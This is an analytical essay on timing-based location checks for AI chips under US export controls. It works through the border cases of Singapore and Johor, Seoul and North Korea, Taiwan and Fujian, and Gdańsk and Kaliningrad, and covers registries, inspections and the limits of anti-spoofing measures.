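Until November 2026, US exporters generally needed no licence to sell advanced chips to buyers in Singapore or Malaysia. Moving a chip from one country to the other was therefore allowed, unless it went to a user the rules barred, such as a Chinese-owned firm.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November, when the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries took effect. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the requirement covers direct exports and re-exports to those countries, and transactions within them. Carrying a chip from Singapore to Johor is a re-export, so it would need its own licence even if the chip had reached Singapore lawfully.

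BIS decides on licence applications case by case. It considers how well the destination runs its own export controls and how closely that country works with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. It could therefore approve a chip for Singapore and refuse the same chip for Malaysia. Moving a chip across the border matters much less for US companies, because recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

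All this could still change, because the rule is interim. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The same rule's restriction on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies applies on both sides of the strait. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so a company with one site in Jurong and another in Johor may have to count both. To enforce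 the restriction, a regulator has to know who the data centres' customers are.

Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that exporting high-performance US AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, required a permit. So for chips going from Johor to Singapore, the border mattered in Malaysian law more than a year before it mattered in the US rules. In November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

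US rules also apply to foreign resellers, but enforcing them abroad is slow. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition, and checking a reseller's records may require help from its government. A technical check that worked across the strait would therefore be valuable.

### Why city servers cannot separate Singapore from Johor

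The Johor Strait is about a kilometre wide at the Causeway. The border distance B for proving that a chip is in Singapore therefore shrinks from 1,970 km to a few kilometres. The table gives the time limit for a server placed inside each of five data-centre districts. The distances are approximate, but an error of a kilometre or two would make little difference.

| District of the server | Distance to the other country | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.1 ms |
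|---|---|---|---|
| Jurong, Singapore | 9 km | 0.06 ms | none |
| Tai Seng, Singapore | 11 km | 0.07 ms | none |
| Ayer Rajah, Singapore | 17 km | 0.11 ms | 1 km |
| Nusajaya Tech Park, Johor | 8 km | 0.05 ms | none |
| Sedenak Tech Park, Johor | 35 km | 0.23 ms | 13 km |

If processing takes 1 ms, no chip in these districts can pass, because all five are well within 150 km of the border. If it takes 0.1 ms, Sedenak becomes workable and Ayer Rajah barely workable. The test would also have to show that a Singapore chip is outside Indonesia, whose nearest islands are within about 20 km of much of the city's south side.

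A server that covers the whole city does even worse. If it is in Tai Seng, the Jurong chip from the earlier example answers in 1.3 ms, which puts it within 195 km of the server. That circle includes all of Singapore and Johor. A chip in Sedenak that processes the challenge in 0.4 ms instead of 1 ms would also answer in 1.3 ms, so the response times would not distinguish the two chips.

Putting a server on each side and comparing the two times cancels out processing time, which is the same in both readings, but a cheating chip can still delay one of its replies. An honest chip in Jurong might answer a Tai Seng server in 1.3 ms and a Sedenak server in 1.7 ms, and the 0.4 ms gap suggests that it is nearer to Tai Seng. A chip in Sedenak would answer the Tai Seng server in 1.9 ms and the Sedenak server in about 1 ms. If it holds back the second reply until 2.3 ms have passed, the gap is again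 0.4 ms, and the readings match those of a Jurong chip that needs 1.6 ms for processing. A regulator who knows how fast that model of chip usually signs might get suspicious, but a slow host computer could also explain the extra time.

Countries a little farther away are easier to rule out. Thailand begins about 560 km from Singapore, so a reply to a Singapore server within 3.7 ms shows that the chip is not in Thailand, and chips in both Jurong and Sedenak should easily reply that fast. A server in Kuala Lumpur, about 290 km from Singapore, can show that a chip in the same city is not in Singapore if the reply arrives within 1.9 ms. Proving that the chip is in Malaysia is harder because Indonesia's Sumatran islands come within about 110 km of Kuala Lumpur, which cuts the limit to 0.7 ms. Regulators can use such checks to confirm a chip's broad region and spot a move to Thailand, but the checks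 would not prove a move across the Causeway.

### Checking the registered site

Timing cannot confirm which building a chip is in if it cannot show which side of the strait the chip is on. Placing many servers close to where chips should be would not prove a chip's location, although IAPS suggests it would allow finer checks, "perhaps even at the data center level". Even the nearest server leaves a 15 km circle of possible locations, which in Jurong would include part of Johor.

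Nearby servers help a regulator notice when a chip has moved. Suppose the fastest reply from a chip in Jurong to the Tai Seng server has been 1.3 ms for months. If the chip moved to Sedenak, its fastest reply would take about 1.9 ms, unless the new connection were much better. A regulator could detect that 0.6 ms jump if the usual minimum stays steady to within 0.1 or 0.2 ms. A move to another building 2 km away would add only about 0.03 ms and would probably go unnoticed. A server inside the building would avoid most of the variation from the outside network, but a cheating owner could move it along with the chips.

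The chip registry supplements timing by recording an address for each chip. IAPS points out that a smuggler would have to register an address near the chip's real location, or the reply times would show that the address was false. Registering a chip in Shenzhen at an address in Johor would not work, because the chip can never answer a Singapore server within 13.1 ms. The registry does not stop an owner from registering a chip in Jurong and running it in Johor.

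Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests could fill part of this gap, and they suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia because the risk of diversion is high there. But their deadline of 24 to 48 hours is too loose here. An owner could drive a chip from Johor to the US embassy in Singapore in an afternoon, or fly one in from southern China in about four hours. Their proposal that owners use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL is more useful here than the deadline, because if the carrier collects the chip from the registered building, the carrier's record shows where the chip was.

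The remaining option is to inspect data centres in person. Avellar and Grunewald propose continuous timing checks, video inspections to corroborate them, and physical inspections for high-risk exports or suspicious readings. An inspector at a data centre in Singapore or Johor can check serial numbers, then have a sample of the running machines sign a fresh challenge. The signatures show that the sampled chips are real, and the inspector can see which building they are in.

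### Chips in warehouses and in transit

In the US replica case, the indictment describes servers that travelled from the United States to Taiwan and on to the South-East Asian buyer, who repacked them for China. They may never have run in the buyer's country, in which case a landmark server in Singapore would have had nothing to time.

A registry could show a regulator which chips had failed to come online. If buyers had been required to bring their chips online within 30 days of delivery, servers delivered in April or May 2025 and then sent to China would have missed that deadline by mid-June, and the regulator would have had a list of them. The manufacturer's audit took place in August. By then, the indictment says, the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with replicas. An earlier warning would not have stopped the shipments, but it would have given investigators two more months to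 follow them and perhaps a chance to block the buyer's next order.

Buyers often have good reasons to keep servers in storage. A new data centre may be waiting for power or cooling, and construction runs late in Johor as it does elsewhere. The replicas were used to support the claim that the machines were still in the warehouse. A regulator could therefore allow storage but limit how long it lasts, and require the owner to power up randomly chosen machines on request. A server needs only a power supply and a network connection to sign a challenge, so this can be done in a warehouse. The check would have exposed the replicas in about an hour, and an honest owner would have to unpack some machines.

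Chips can also disappear after they have been running. GeoComply cites a December 2025 report by The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used chips smuggled in this way. Intermediaries reportedly installed the chips in data centres in unnamed countries, then dismantled them and shipped them to China after the server makers had inspected them. If that is right, inspection failed because it happened only once, and regular timing checks would have detected the removal because the chips would have stopped replying when they were unplugged.

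Individual chips occasionally stop replying for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a cluster of 2,000 chips in Johor would lose about nine a year. If 200 stopped replying in the same week, hardware faults would be an unlikely explanation. The cause could still be a power cut, a network fault or a planned upgrade, so the regulator should first ask the owner, then send someone if the chips still don't reply.

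None of this would expose a smuggled chip in China if its new owner blocked all contact with landmark servers, and the owner could still use the chip as normal. IAPS discusses region locking, in which a chip that cannot confirm its location shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. That would penalise a smuggler who blocked the checks, but a long network failure would also disable or slow an honest owner's chip in Johor. The chip would need its own reliable clock to measure the time since its last successful check.

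## Seoul and Taipei: permitted cities near prohibited territory

Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Seoul is about 350 km from Chinese territory, and Hsinchu, on Taiwan's west coast, is about 125 km from it. North Korea begins 38 km from the centre of Seoul. A regulator who wants to clear honest chips in these places needs time limits of 0.25 to about 2 milliseconds, compared with 13 milliseconds for Singapore.

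### Ruling out China from Seoul

The part of China nearest to Seoul is the port area at the mouth of the Yalu River, on the border with North Korea, at about 350 km, compared with about 380 km for the Shandong peninsula across the Yellow Sea. A server in central Seoul can therefore accept any reply that takes less than 2.3 ms. The placement rule allows 133 km of cable if processing takes 1 ms, and 223 km if it takes 0.1 ms.

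If the cable is 1.5 times as long as the straight line, 133 km of cable reaches places up to 89 km away. These include Incheon on the coast, the Pangyo technology district and Suwon to the south, and Chuncheon to the north-east. A chip in Incheon, 27 km from the server, would reply in about 1.4 ms even with 1 ms of processing. That reply time would place the chip within about 210 km of Seoul, a circle that ends 140 km short of China.

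Real Korean routes are slower than that. Microsoft has one cloud region in Seoul and another in Busan, according to Netify's *Microsoft Azure*, a directory of network locations. The cities are about 325 km apart, so a round trip over straight fibre would take 3.3 ms. Microsoft reported a median of 8 ms for the 30 days to 19 June 2024, and a year later it reported 8 ms in one direction and 9 ms in the other. If every route around Seoul were as slow for its length, the 2.3 ms limit would cover chips within about 50 km of the server. Chips in Chuncheon would then fail, but those in Incheon, Pangyo and Suwon would still pass.

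These figures may also be worse than a landmark server would get, because they come from Microsoft's private backbone. According to the implementation memo that builds on the IAPS report, private backbones can add delay, and servers should go in data centres that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers.

The Busan measurement also shows that one server cannot cover the whole country. If a chip in Busan answers the Seoul server in 8 ms, the bound on its distance is 800 km at fibre speed and 1,200 km at vacuum speed. Even the smaller circle contains Dalian, Shenyang and Qingdao. A 10 ms reply raises the bound to between 1,000 and 1,500 km, and the circle then includes Beijing, Shanghai and much of eastern China.

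Busan therefore needs its own server. It is about 620 km from China, which gives a limit of 4.1 ms and allows 313 km of cable if processing takes 1 ms. The Busan server is also better for Daejeon than the Seoul server because it is farther from China. Daejeon is about 140 km from Seoul and 200 km from Busan. If cables are 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance, the Seoul route would be 210 km, well over its 133 km allowance, while the Busan route would be 300 km, just within its 313 km allowance. Gwangju, in the south-west, is also about 200 km from Busan. Two servers could rule out China for every large city in mainland South Korea, but with almost no margin in Daejeon and Gwangju. Giving those two cities their own servers would bring the total to four.

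A smuggler would need a private line just to come close to the Seoul limit. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, which is more than 150 times the limit. That is roughly the same as the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

### Ruling out North Korea by timing

The North Korean land nearest Seoul is to the north-west, across the Han estuary. The table gives the limits for servers at five places in and around Seoul, and in Busan.

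| Server | Distance to North Korea | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.1 ms | Longest cable, p = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paju | 10 km | 0.07 ms | none | none |
| Central Seoul | 38 km | 0.25 ms | 15 km | none |
| Songdo, Incheon | 43 km | 0.29 ms | 19 km | none |
| Anyang | 50 km | 0.33 ms | 23 km | none |
| Pangyo | 58 km | 0.39 ms | 29 km | none |
| Busan | 360 km | 2.4 ms | 230 km | 140 km |

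In Busan the test is easy, and the server that rules out China also rules out North Korea. Around Seoul the test works only if processing is very fast. If processing takes 0.1 ms, a server in central Seoul can rule out North Korea for chips up to 15 km of cable away, or 7 to 8 km across the city if the cable is twice as long as the straight line. At 0.2 ms the limit is 5 km of cable, which may not reach the next district. At 0.25 ms, a chip in central Seoul fails the test even if the server is in the same room.

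A regulator who wanted this test would therefore need a server within a few kilometres of each data centre, which might mean about ten for the whole capital region. Putting the servers south of the chips they time would help. With 0.1 ms of processing and a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance, a server can be 18 km from a chip in central Seoul if it is to the south-east, directly away from the border, but only 7 km away if it is towards the border. The test would not work in Paju however many servers the regulator installed, because a chip 10 km from the border would have to process the challenge in less than 0.07 ms.

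Better protocol design could reduce the processing time. During the timed exchange, the chip could answer with a short code computed from a secret key, which takes much less work than a digital signature, and then sign a record of the exchange after the clock has stopped. But the firewall, the switches and the host computer would still add delay, and at these distances each delay matters. A delay of 0.05 ms would go unnoticed in Singapore, but in central Seoul it uses up 5 km of the 15 km of cable.

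### Whether timing has to rule out North Korea

IAPS set North Korea aside in the Osaka example because the country has so little internet connectivity. Aben, in *The Internet in North Korea*, found only 1,024 internet addresses registered to the country in 2015, all belonging to one organisation, Star Joint Venture. Public routing data showed a single outside network, China Unicom, carrying their traffic. CircleID (2017), quoting the network analyst Doug Madory, reported that a second route opened on 1 October 2017 through the Russian company TransTelekom. Madory also said that only a few members of the elite could reportedly use the internet. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found a third path, a block of addresses that came from a Russian satellite firm and appeared to be in Lebanon. Xataka On's *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend* describes two fibre links, one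 to China and one to Russia. Internet Society's *North Korea* rates the diversity of the country's outside connections as poor.

For Seoul, these facts support a firmer argument than the one IAPS made for Osaka. If a chip in North Korea can reach the South only through China, its traffic must cover at least 350 km between Chinese territory and Seoul in each direction. That round trip takes more than 2.3 ms even at vacuum speed, so the limit that rules out chips in China rules out this chip too. The Russian route is longer still, because Russia is over 600 km from Seoul. A satellite link would also be too slow. Starlink's satellites, for example, orbit at about 550 km, so a round trip through one takes at least 7.3 ms.

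A North Korean chip could pass the Seoul test only over a direct link into South Korea. The argument therefore depends on no such link existing. This is a narrower assumption than "North Korea is badly connected", and South Korean authorities are well placed to check it.

The absence of a direct link across the border is still an assumption, and there are reasons not to accept it too readily. The Han estuary is only about 2 km wide at its narrowest, and a radio or laser beam can cross that without a cable. Kaesong, a North Korean city, is about 60 km from central Seoul. A chip there with a straight vacuum-speed connection would answer in about 1.4 ms, including 1 ms of processing, the same as the honest chip in Incheon.

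A chip in North Korea with a direct link to a relay in South Korea might not show the suspicious address or odd network route that IAPS expects, because the relay would have a South Korean address and a normal route to the server. O'Gara and colleagues support using this kind of network evidence to complement timing, particularly for chip users close to controlled borders, where accuracy matters most, but they don't consider it sufficient on its own.

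Aben points out that the public routing tables also do not show how many cables run between Star Joint Venture and its Chinese partner, or how much they can carry. Researchers had found addresses registered under the name of North Korea's state telecommunications company inside blocks assigned to China. Aben's records show two Chinese blocks losing their connection in a pattern similar to the North Korean network's around 20 August 2015, but not during an outage ten days earlier. During the earlier outage, 20 to 35% of test queries to North Korea's name servers still got an answer, although the routing tables showed no way to reach them. Aben suggests that the answers came through a connection outside the public routing system, or from someone faking the servers. This evidence does not prove that there was a hidden link, but it shows that outsiders could have missed one.

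Unlike a distance bound, a conclusion about a network can also go out of date. A 2015 claim that all North Korean traffic passes through China Unicom would have been wrong two years later.

North Korea could use a smuggled chip without connecting it to any landmark server. The chip would need to reply quickly only if someone wanted it to appear to still be at its registered site in South Korea, to avoid raising an alarm. That would require a radio or laser link across one of the most closely guarded borders in the world, and an accomplice with a receiver on the southern side. Buying chips through a third country and letting them go silent looks much easier.

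It seems reasonable not to require timing proof that a chip in Seoul is outside North Korea, provided the regulator does not claim to have such proof. A record could say that the reply time shows the chip is outside China, and that the conclusion that it is outside North Korea assumes there is no direct link across the border. If a new cable or radio link between the two Koreas appears, or if prosecutors find a smuggling route through Paju, the regulator would know which records to review. For data centres close to the border, an occasional inspection would deal with the remaining doubt at less cost than a server for each building.

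### Taiwan's west coast

The same solution is not available in Taiwan, because the prohibited territory across the water is China, which has a large and well-connected network. Taiwan's data centres and chip plants are mostly on the west coast, facing the Chinese province of Fujian. The nearest land held by China to Taipei and Hsinchu is a group of small islands around Pingtan. For Taichung it is other islets off the Fujian coast, and for Tainan it is the mainland coast near Quanzhou.

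| Server | Distance to nearest land held by China | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.1 ms | p = 0.5 ms | p = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei | 165 km | 1.1 ms | 100 km | 60 km | 10 km |
| Hsinchu | 125 km | 0.83 ms | 73 km | 33 km | none |
| Taichung | 160 km | 1.07 ms | 97 km | 57 km | 7 km |
| Tainan | 235 km | 1.57 ms | 147 km | 107 km | 57 km |

If processing takes 0.1 ms and cables are 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance, three servers in Taipei, Taichung and Tainan barely cover the coast from Taipei to Kaohsiung. Hsinchu is 62 km from the Taipei server, which has a range of 67 km. Hsinchu is the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, so it is an obvious place for a fourth server.

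With 0.5 ms of processing, all four servers are needed. The Taipei server reaches 40 km, the Hsinchu server 22 km, the Taichung server 38 km and the Tainan server 71 km, which is enough to cover Kaohsiung. This leaves gaps between Hsinchu and Taichung and between Taichung and Tainan. Whether they matter depends on who builds data centres there.

The west coast needs four servers if processing takes half a millisecond or less. If it takes 1 ms, the Taipei server clears only chips within about 7 km and the Taichung server only those within about 5 km. No number of servers can then cover Hsinchu, because a chip would have to be at least 150 km from China to pass, and Hsinchu is closer than that. Additional servers would help only in and around Taipei, Taichung and the south.

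A server on Taiwan's east coast, on the far side of the chips from China, would help only if a short cable across the mountains connected it to the west coast. Hualien is about 235 km from Chinese-held land and 95 km from Taichung. With 0.1 ms of processing, a server there could verify a chip up to 146 km away by cable. A cable to Taichung that went around the mountains through Taipei would be at least 250 km long.

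Relaxing the limits by assuming fibre speed would raise the Hsinchu limit from 0.83 ms to 1.25 ms, so a chip with 1 ms of processing could pass if its cable were shorter than 25 km. However, a smuggler could exploit the difference between the two speeds with a single radio hop across the Taiwan Strait, whereas the Osaka example would have required several hundred kilometres of radio or laser link. Two dishes on hills about 300 m high have a line of sight over 125 km of sea. A chip on the Pingtan islands with 0.4 ms of processing and such a link to a helper near Hsinchu would answer in about 1.23 ms, just under the fibre-speed limit.

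Such a link would still be conspicuous, and the smuggler would need a receiving station in Taiwan. But the equipment is ordinary, and the Chinese state controls the other end. Of the cases so far, Taiwan is where it is hardest to give up the assumption that signals travel at vacuum speed, and also where that assumption puts honest chips at the greatest disadvantage. Shortening the processing time is the better remedy.

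### Kinmen and Matsu

Taiwan also governs two groups of small islands close to the Chinese coast. The main town on Kinmen, opposite Xiamen, is about 10 km from the nearest land held by China, and parts of the shore are within a few kilometres. A server in the town would have a limit of 0.07 ms, so even a chip beside it could pass only if its processing took less time than that. The situation is nearly the same on the Matsu islands, farther north.

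Servers on Taiwan's main island cannot distinguish a chip in Kinmen from one in Xiamen, because Kinmen is more than 200 km from Taichung and much closer to Xiamen. Both chips would answer too slowly to pass. The simplest solution is a licence for Taiwan that covers only the main island, or that requires a physical inspection of any controlled chip on Kinmen or Matsu. Then owners could not excuse a failed timing test by saying they had moved the chip to Kinmen, and the regulator would not have to design a network around a few small islands.

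### How dense the coverage should be

The implementation memo names the borders between Taiwan and China and between South and North Korea as places that "require particularly dense coverage due to smuggling risks". The calculations only partly support this advice.

Two to four servers are enough to distinguish South Korea from China, and about four are enough for Taiwan's west coast. This is close to the density IAPS recommends for East Asia in general. A fifth or tenth server in Hsinchu would not change which chips can pass there.

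A dense network would make a difference only against North Korea, and then only if processing takes well under 0.25 ms. Even if the regulator decides that the proof is worth having, it should find out how quickly chips in real data centres can answer before it buys any servers. If they take 0.3 ms, even ten servers in Seoul would be useless against North Korea.

The memo's reasoning applies to estimates based on typical delays, which do improve with more servers nearby. According to the memo, errors of tens to low hundreds of kilometres are good enough for export controls, which may be true in most of the world. But the European research it cites has an error of 100 km, which is more than twice the distance from Seoul to North Korea and most of the distance from Hsinchu to Pingtan. An estimate with that error could not show which side of either border a chip is on.

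IAPS notes that placing many servers close to the chips requires several sites in each city, which raises costs and gives an attacker more machines to break into. The added security risk matters for the exclusion test because one fast reply from one server is enough to clear a chip. An attacker who controlled any one of ten servers in Seoul could report a fast reply that never happened. A regulator could require two servers to agree, but both would have to be close enough for the chip to pass, and placing servers that close is already difficult in Seoul.

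Avellar and Grunewald also recommend dense networks of timing servers, but they would place them near countries with a high risk of diversion and in or near major data-centre hubs, rather than by closeness to a border. The smuggling cases that US prosecutors have described run mainly through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, with Taiwan as a stop on the way for AI servers that may never have been switched on there. On that evidence, the risk of diversion around Seoul and Taipei does not obviously justify more timing servers than the geometry requires.

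For sites near a border, the memo suggests adding secure satellite positioning. Galileo, the European counterpart of GPS, can sign its navigation data, so a receiver can check that the data came from Galileo's satellites. Data-centre owners would have to install antennas, but the position could be accurate enough for Paju or Kinmen, where timing cannot work. But it would not show that the chip is where the antenna is. An owner could leave the antenna on a roof in Paju and relay its signal to a chip across the border, and the signatures would still be genuine. A timing check between the antenna and the chip would face the same limit of 15 km for each 0.1 ms of processing. Somebody would still have to visit the few data centres that close to prohibited territory.

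## Gdańsk and Kaliningrad: a land border about 65 kilometres away

Kaliningrad is a Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, between Poland and Lithuania. IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that might run a chip in Kaliningrad and make it appear to be in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away. The border near Seoul is sealed and a strait separates Taiwan from mainland China, but two road crossings between Poland and Kaliningrad were still open in July 2026, so a chip could be driven across in a van.

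### Measuring to the border

The Russian border is about 65 km from central Gdańsk, not 100 km. It crosses the Vistula Spit, a thin strip of sand that runs along the coast towards Gdańsk. The city of Kaliningrad is about 125 km from central Gdańsk.

A server in Gdańsk would accept any reply under 0.83 ms if its limit were based on the 125 km to Kaliningrad. A chip just over the border on the spit, with 0.1 ms of processing, could reply in 0.75 ms over a straight, ordinary fibre and pass. Basing the limit on the distance to the border lowers it to 0.43 ms, which no link from Russian soil can meet.

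Export rules apply to the whole territory, so a regulator has reason to measure to the border, even where it crosses a sandbar. A data centre is unlikely there, but a few servers fit in a shipping container. Measuring to the nearest Russian towns instead, about 85 km from Gdańsk, would gain 0.13 ms, but the regulator would need to regularly review its list of plausible sites.

| Server | Nearest prohibited territory | Distance | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.1 ms | p = 0.5 ms | p = 1 ms |
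|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Russia | 65 km | 0.43 ms | 33 km | none | none |
| Warsaw | Russia | 235 km | 1.57 ms | 147 km | 107 km | 57 km |
| Warsaw | Belarus | 148 km | 0.99 ms | 89 km | 49 km | none |

Warsaw has two rows because the United States restricts chip exports to Belarus much as it does those to Russia, and Belarus is closer to Warsaw than Russia is. If both countries count as prohibited, a chip in Warsaw with 1 ms of processing time fails the test even when it is beside the server.

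The Warsaw server cannot show that a chip in Gdańsk is outside Russia. Gdańsk is about 285 km from Warsaw, farther than the nearest part of Russia, so any circle around Warsaw that is large enough to include Gdańsk also includes part of Kaliningrad. Faster processing or a better cable would not change that.

Gdańsk therefore needs its own server. With 0.1 ms of processing and a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight line, that server reaches 22 km, which covers Sopot and barely Gdynia. If processing takes more than 0.43 ms, no chip in central Gdańsk can pass, wherever the regulator puts the server. The limit is stricter in Elbląg, about 35 km from the border, where a chip has to process the challenge in less than 0.23 ms.

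### What an uncooperative owner can change

IAPS sorts chip owners by how much they would spend on cheating and how much they fear getting caught. A large US technology company would spend little and fears getting caught. A shell company might spend a lot but wants to stay hidden, and a hostile state may not care who finds out. A check that relies on the owner's good behaviour may be enough for the technology company, but servers near Kaliningrad have to work against shell companies and hostile states.

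Such an owner can delay replies, which enlarges the area where the chip could be. IAPS points out that adding several hundred kilometres to the estimate for a chip in Kaliningrad would make Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia, Belarus, Ukraine, Sweden and Poland all plausible locations. This helps the owner only if the regulator checks whether the reply is consistent with the registered address. IAPS cites Gondree and Peterson (2013), who use the same test to check where cloud companies store data and therefore don't regard added delay as an attack.

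Near a border, checking whether the registered address lies inside the circle is useless, because a circle centred on a server in Gdańsk always contains Gdańsk, however slow the reply. A chip in the city of Kaliningrad with a straight cable would answer in about 1.4 ms. That gives a circle with a radius of about 205 km, which would contain a registered address in Gdańsk without any tampering.

The owner can also use a private line to beat a limit calibrated to ordinary traffic. Researchers who infer distance from delay have often assumed that internet traffic covers distance at about four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 133 km per ms. At that speed, the limit for the Gdańsk server would be 0.98 ms, which a good private line from the Russian side could beat.

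### A hard limit and a nearby server

IAPS deals with the slow replies by setting a hard time limit, so added delay can only make a chip fail. Whether the limit also works against a faster line depends on the signal speed used to set it. The table compares three limits for a server in Gdańsk. It assumes that the honest chips are 5 km of cable from the server, and that the diverted chip is just over the border and has a processing time of 0.1 ms.

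| Chip and connection | Reply time | Limit for typical traffic, 0.98 ms | Limit at fibre speed, 0.65 ms | Limit at vacuum speed, 0.43 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, p = 0.1 ms | 0.15 ms | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Honest, p = 0.5 ms | 0.55 ms | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Honest, p = 0.8 ms | 0.85 ms | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Diverted, typical connection | 1.08 ms | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Diverted, straight private fibre | 0.75 ms | Pass | Fail | Fail |
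| Diverted, straight link at vacuum speed | 0.53 ms | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The limit based on typical traffic rejects the fewest honest chips, but it also passes a diverted chip with a fast connection. That chip answers sooner than the slowest honest one, so any limit that admits the honest chip also admits the diverted one. The fibre-speed limit already assumes a straight cable, so a diverted chip could pass only by using a link faster than fibre. The vacuum-speed limit stops every diverted chip, because even one with no processing time would need 0.43 ms to answer from the border.

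The stricter limit gives that certainty, but it rejects any honest owner's chip in Gdańsk that needs between 0.43 and 0.65 ms for processing, even if the chip is next to the server. It also reduces the area one server can cover. With 0.1 ms of processing and a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight line, the server's reach falls from 37 km under the fibre-speed limit to 22 km under the vacuum-speed limit, which leaves a bit more than a third of the area.

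IAPS's other answer is to put many servers near where chips are supposed to be. It expects this to defeat most attempts to slow down or speed up all replies together, because a chip in the middle of the estimated area stays inside it when the area grows or shrinks. This placement would probably not stop an owner who changes the replies to some servers and not others.

In the exclusion test, every 10 km of cable between the server and the chips uses up 0.1 ms of the 0.43 ms limit, while moving the server 10 km farther from the border adds only 0.07 ms to the limit. The best place for the server is therefore as close to the chips as possible, ideally in the same data centre. If one server has to cover several sites, the western side of the city is best. A second or third server in Gdańsk adds almost nothing.

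A 2024 post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, suggests a way to keep honest owners from failing the check when the network is congested. The server sends an ordinary ping to the chip's reported network address, then times the signed reply and subtracts the ping time. The remainder should be the chip's signing time, which the regulator can measure in a laboratory beforehand. Any excess suggests that the chip is not in the same place as the machine that answered the ping.

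This would remove congestion from the reading, but the owner controls the machine that answers the ping. The post concedes that an owner could delay those replies, and proposes comparing them with pings to neighbouring addresses. I would still not use the subtraction to clear a chip. The main strength of the hard limit is that added delay can't help a cheat, but with the subtraction it can, because a slower ping makes the chip's own share of the delay look smaller. The subtraction is better suited to explaining why an honest chip in Gdańsk has failed.

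### What the registry adds

IAPS recommends a chip registry mainly because it makes a false location harder to maintain. If a test estimates where a chip is, the deception stays reliably hidden only when the chip is within several hundred kilometres of its registered address. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Canada but running in South Africa. Delaying all its replies enough to make both places plausible would produce an estimate so vague that it would attract attention. Somebody supplying Kaliningrad would therefore want addresses in northern Poland or Lithuania, and the registry would show how many chips firms there had acquired.

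Under a hard limit, a chip in Kaliningrad fails whatever its registered address, so registering it nearby no longer helps. The registry is still useful because the regulator can use it to choose which server should time the chip. If a chip in Gdańsk reports only to Warsaw, its reply takes at least 2.9 ms, which is too long to rule out Russia. Without a registered address, the regulator would not know that a closer server could have ruled it out.

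An address also lets the regulator check whether the building could hold the chips registered there. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector who doesn't know the exact serial numbers can still learn a lot from a site that could not house the number of chips it is supposed to hold. If 2,000 chips were registered to a few rooms above a shop in Gdańsk, the site would deserve a visit whatever the reply times were.

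### Can a chip ever look nearer than it is?

In a paper on the Chip Security Act, published with the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that campaigns for American technological superiority, GeoComply claims that added delay can make a chip look farther away, but that nobody can make it look nearer because of the "maximum speed of data". IAPS disagrees, as do Avellar and Grunewald, and all of them warn that a faster private connection can make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

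The claim is correct for the physical bound. A chip 65 km from a server cannot answer in less than 0.43 ms, so it cannot appear to be within 64 km if the server converts time to distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. The claim also requires the chip itself to answer. GeoComply assumes this because its scheme relies on a private key that nobody can extract from the chip.

The claim is wrong for calibrated estimates. Suppose the diverted chip in the table answers in 0.75 ms over its private fibre. A system that assumes 133 km per ms places it about 50 km from the server, when it is 65 km away and in Russia. The physical bound for the same reply is 113 km, which correctly does not rule out Russia.

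GeoComply's paper doesn't distinguish between the two. It explains that round-trip times can be converted to approximate distances because internet signals travel at predictable speeds, which is the reasoning behind a calibrated estimate. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposes a location check for web servers, reports a strong correlation between delay and distance but warns that the common schemes can be manipulated. The correlation comes from ordinary connections, so it may not hold for a smuggler who chooses an unusual one.

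The same GeoComply paper lists reasons why honest replies are slow, including cables that go around mountains, congestion, and equipment inside the data centre. These are good reasons to calibrate, because a purely physical limit rejects many honest chips. GeoComply says that a well-designed system will improve accuracy and detect complex spoofing, but doesn't explain how. Its advertising page, *Location verification for export controls*, describes the service as a "physics-grounded mechanism" to help determine whether a device is in its declared jurisdiction. A regulator considering such a product for northern Poland should ask what signal speed it assumes, and what share of honest chips in Gdańsk would pass if it assumed the speed of light in a vacuum.

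### What a missed limit proves

The honest chip's 0.55 ms response shows that it is somewhere within a circle with a radius of about 83 km, which extends some 18 km past the nearest point of Russian territory. Most of the circle is Poland and the Baltic Sea, and the response time does not make the Russian part any more likely than the rest. In IAPS's wording, a restricted location "cannot be ruled out".

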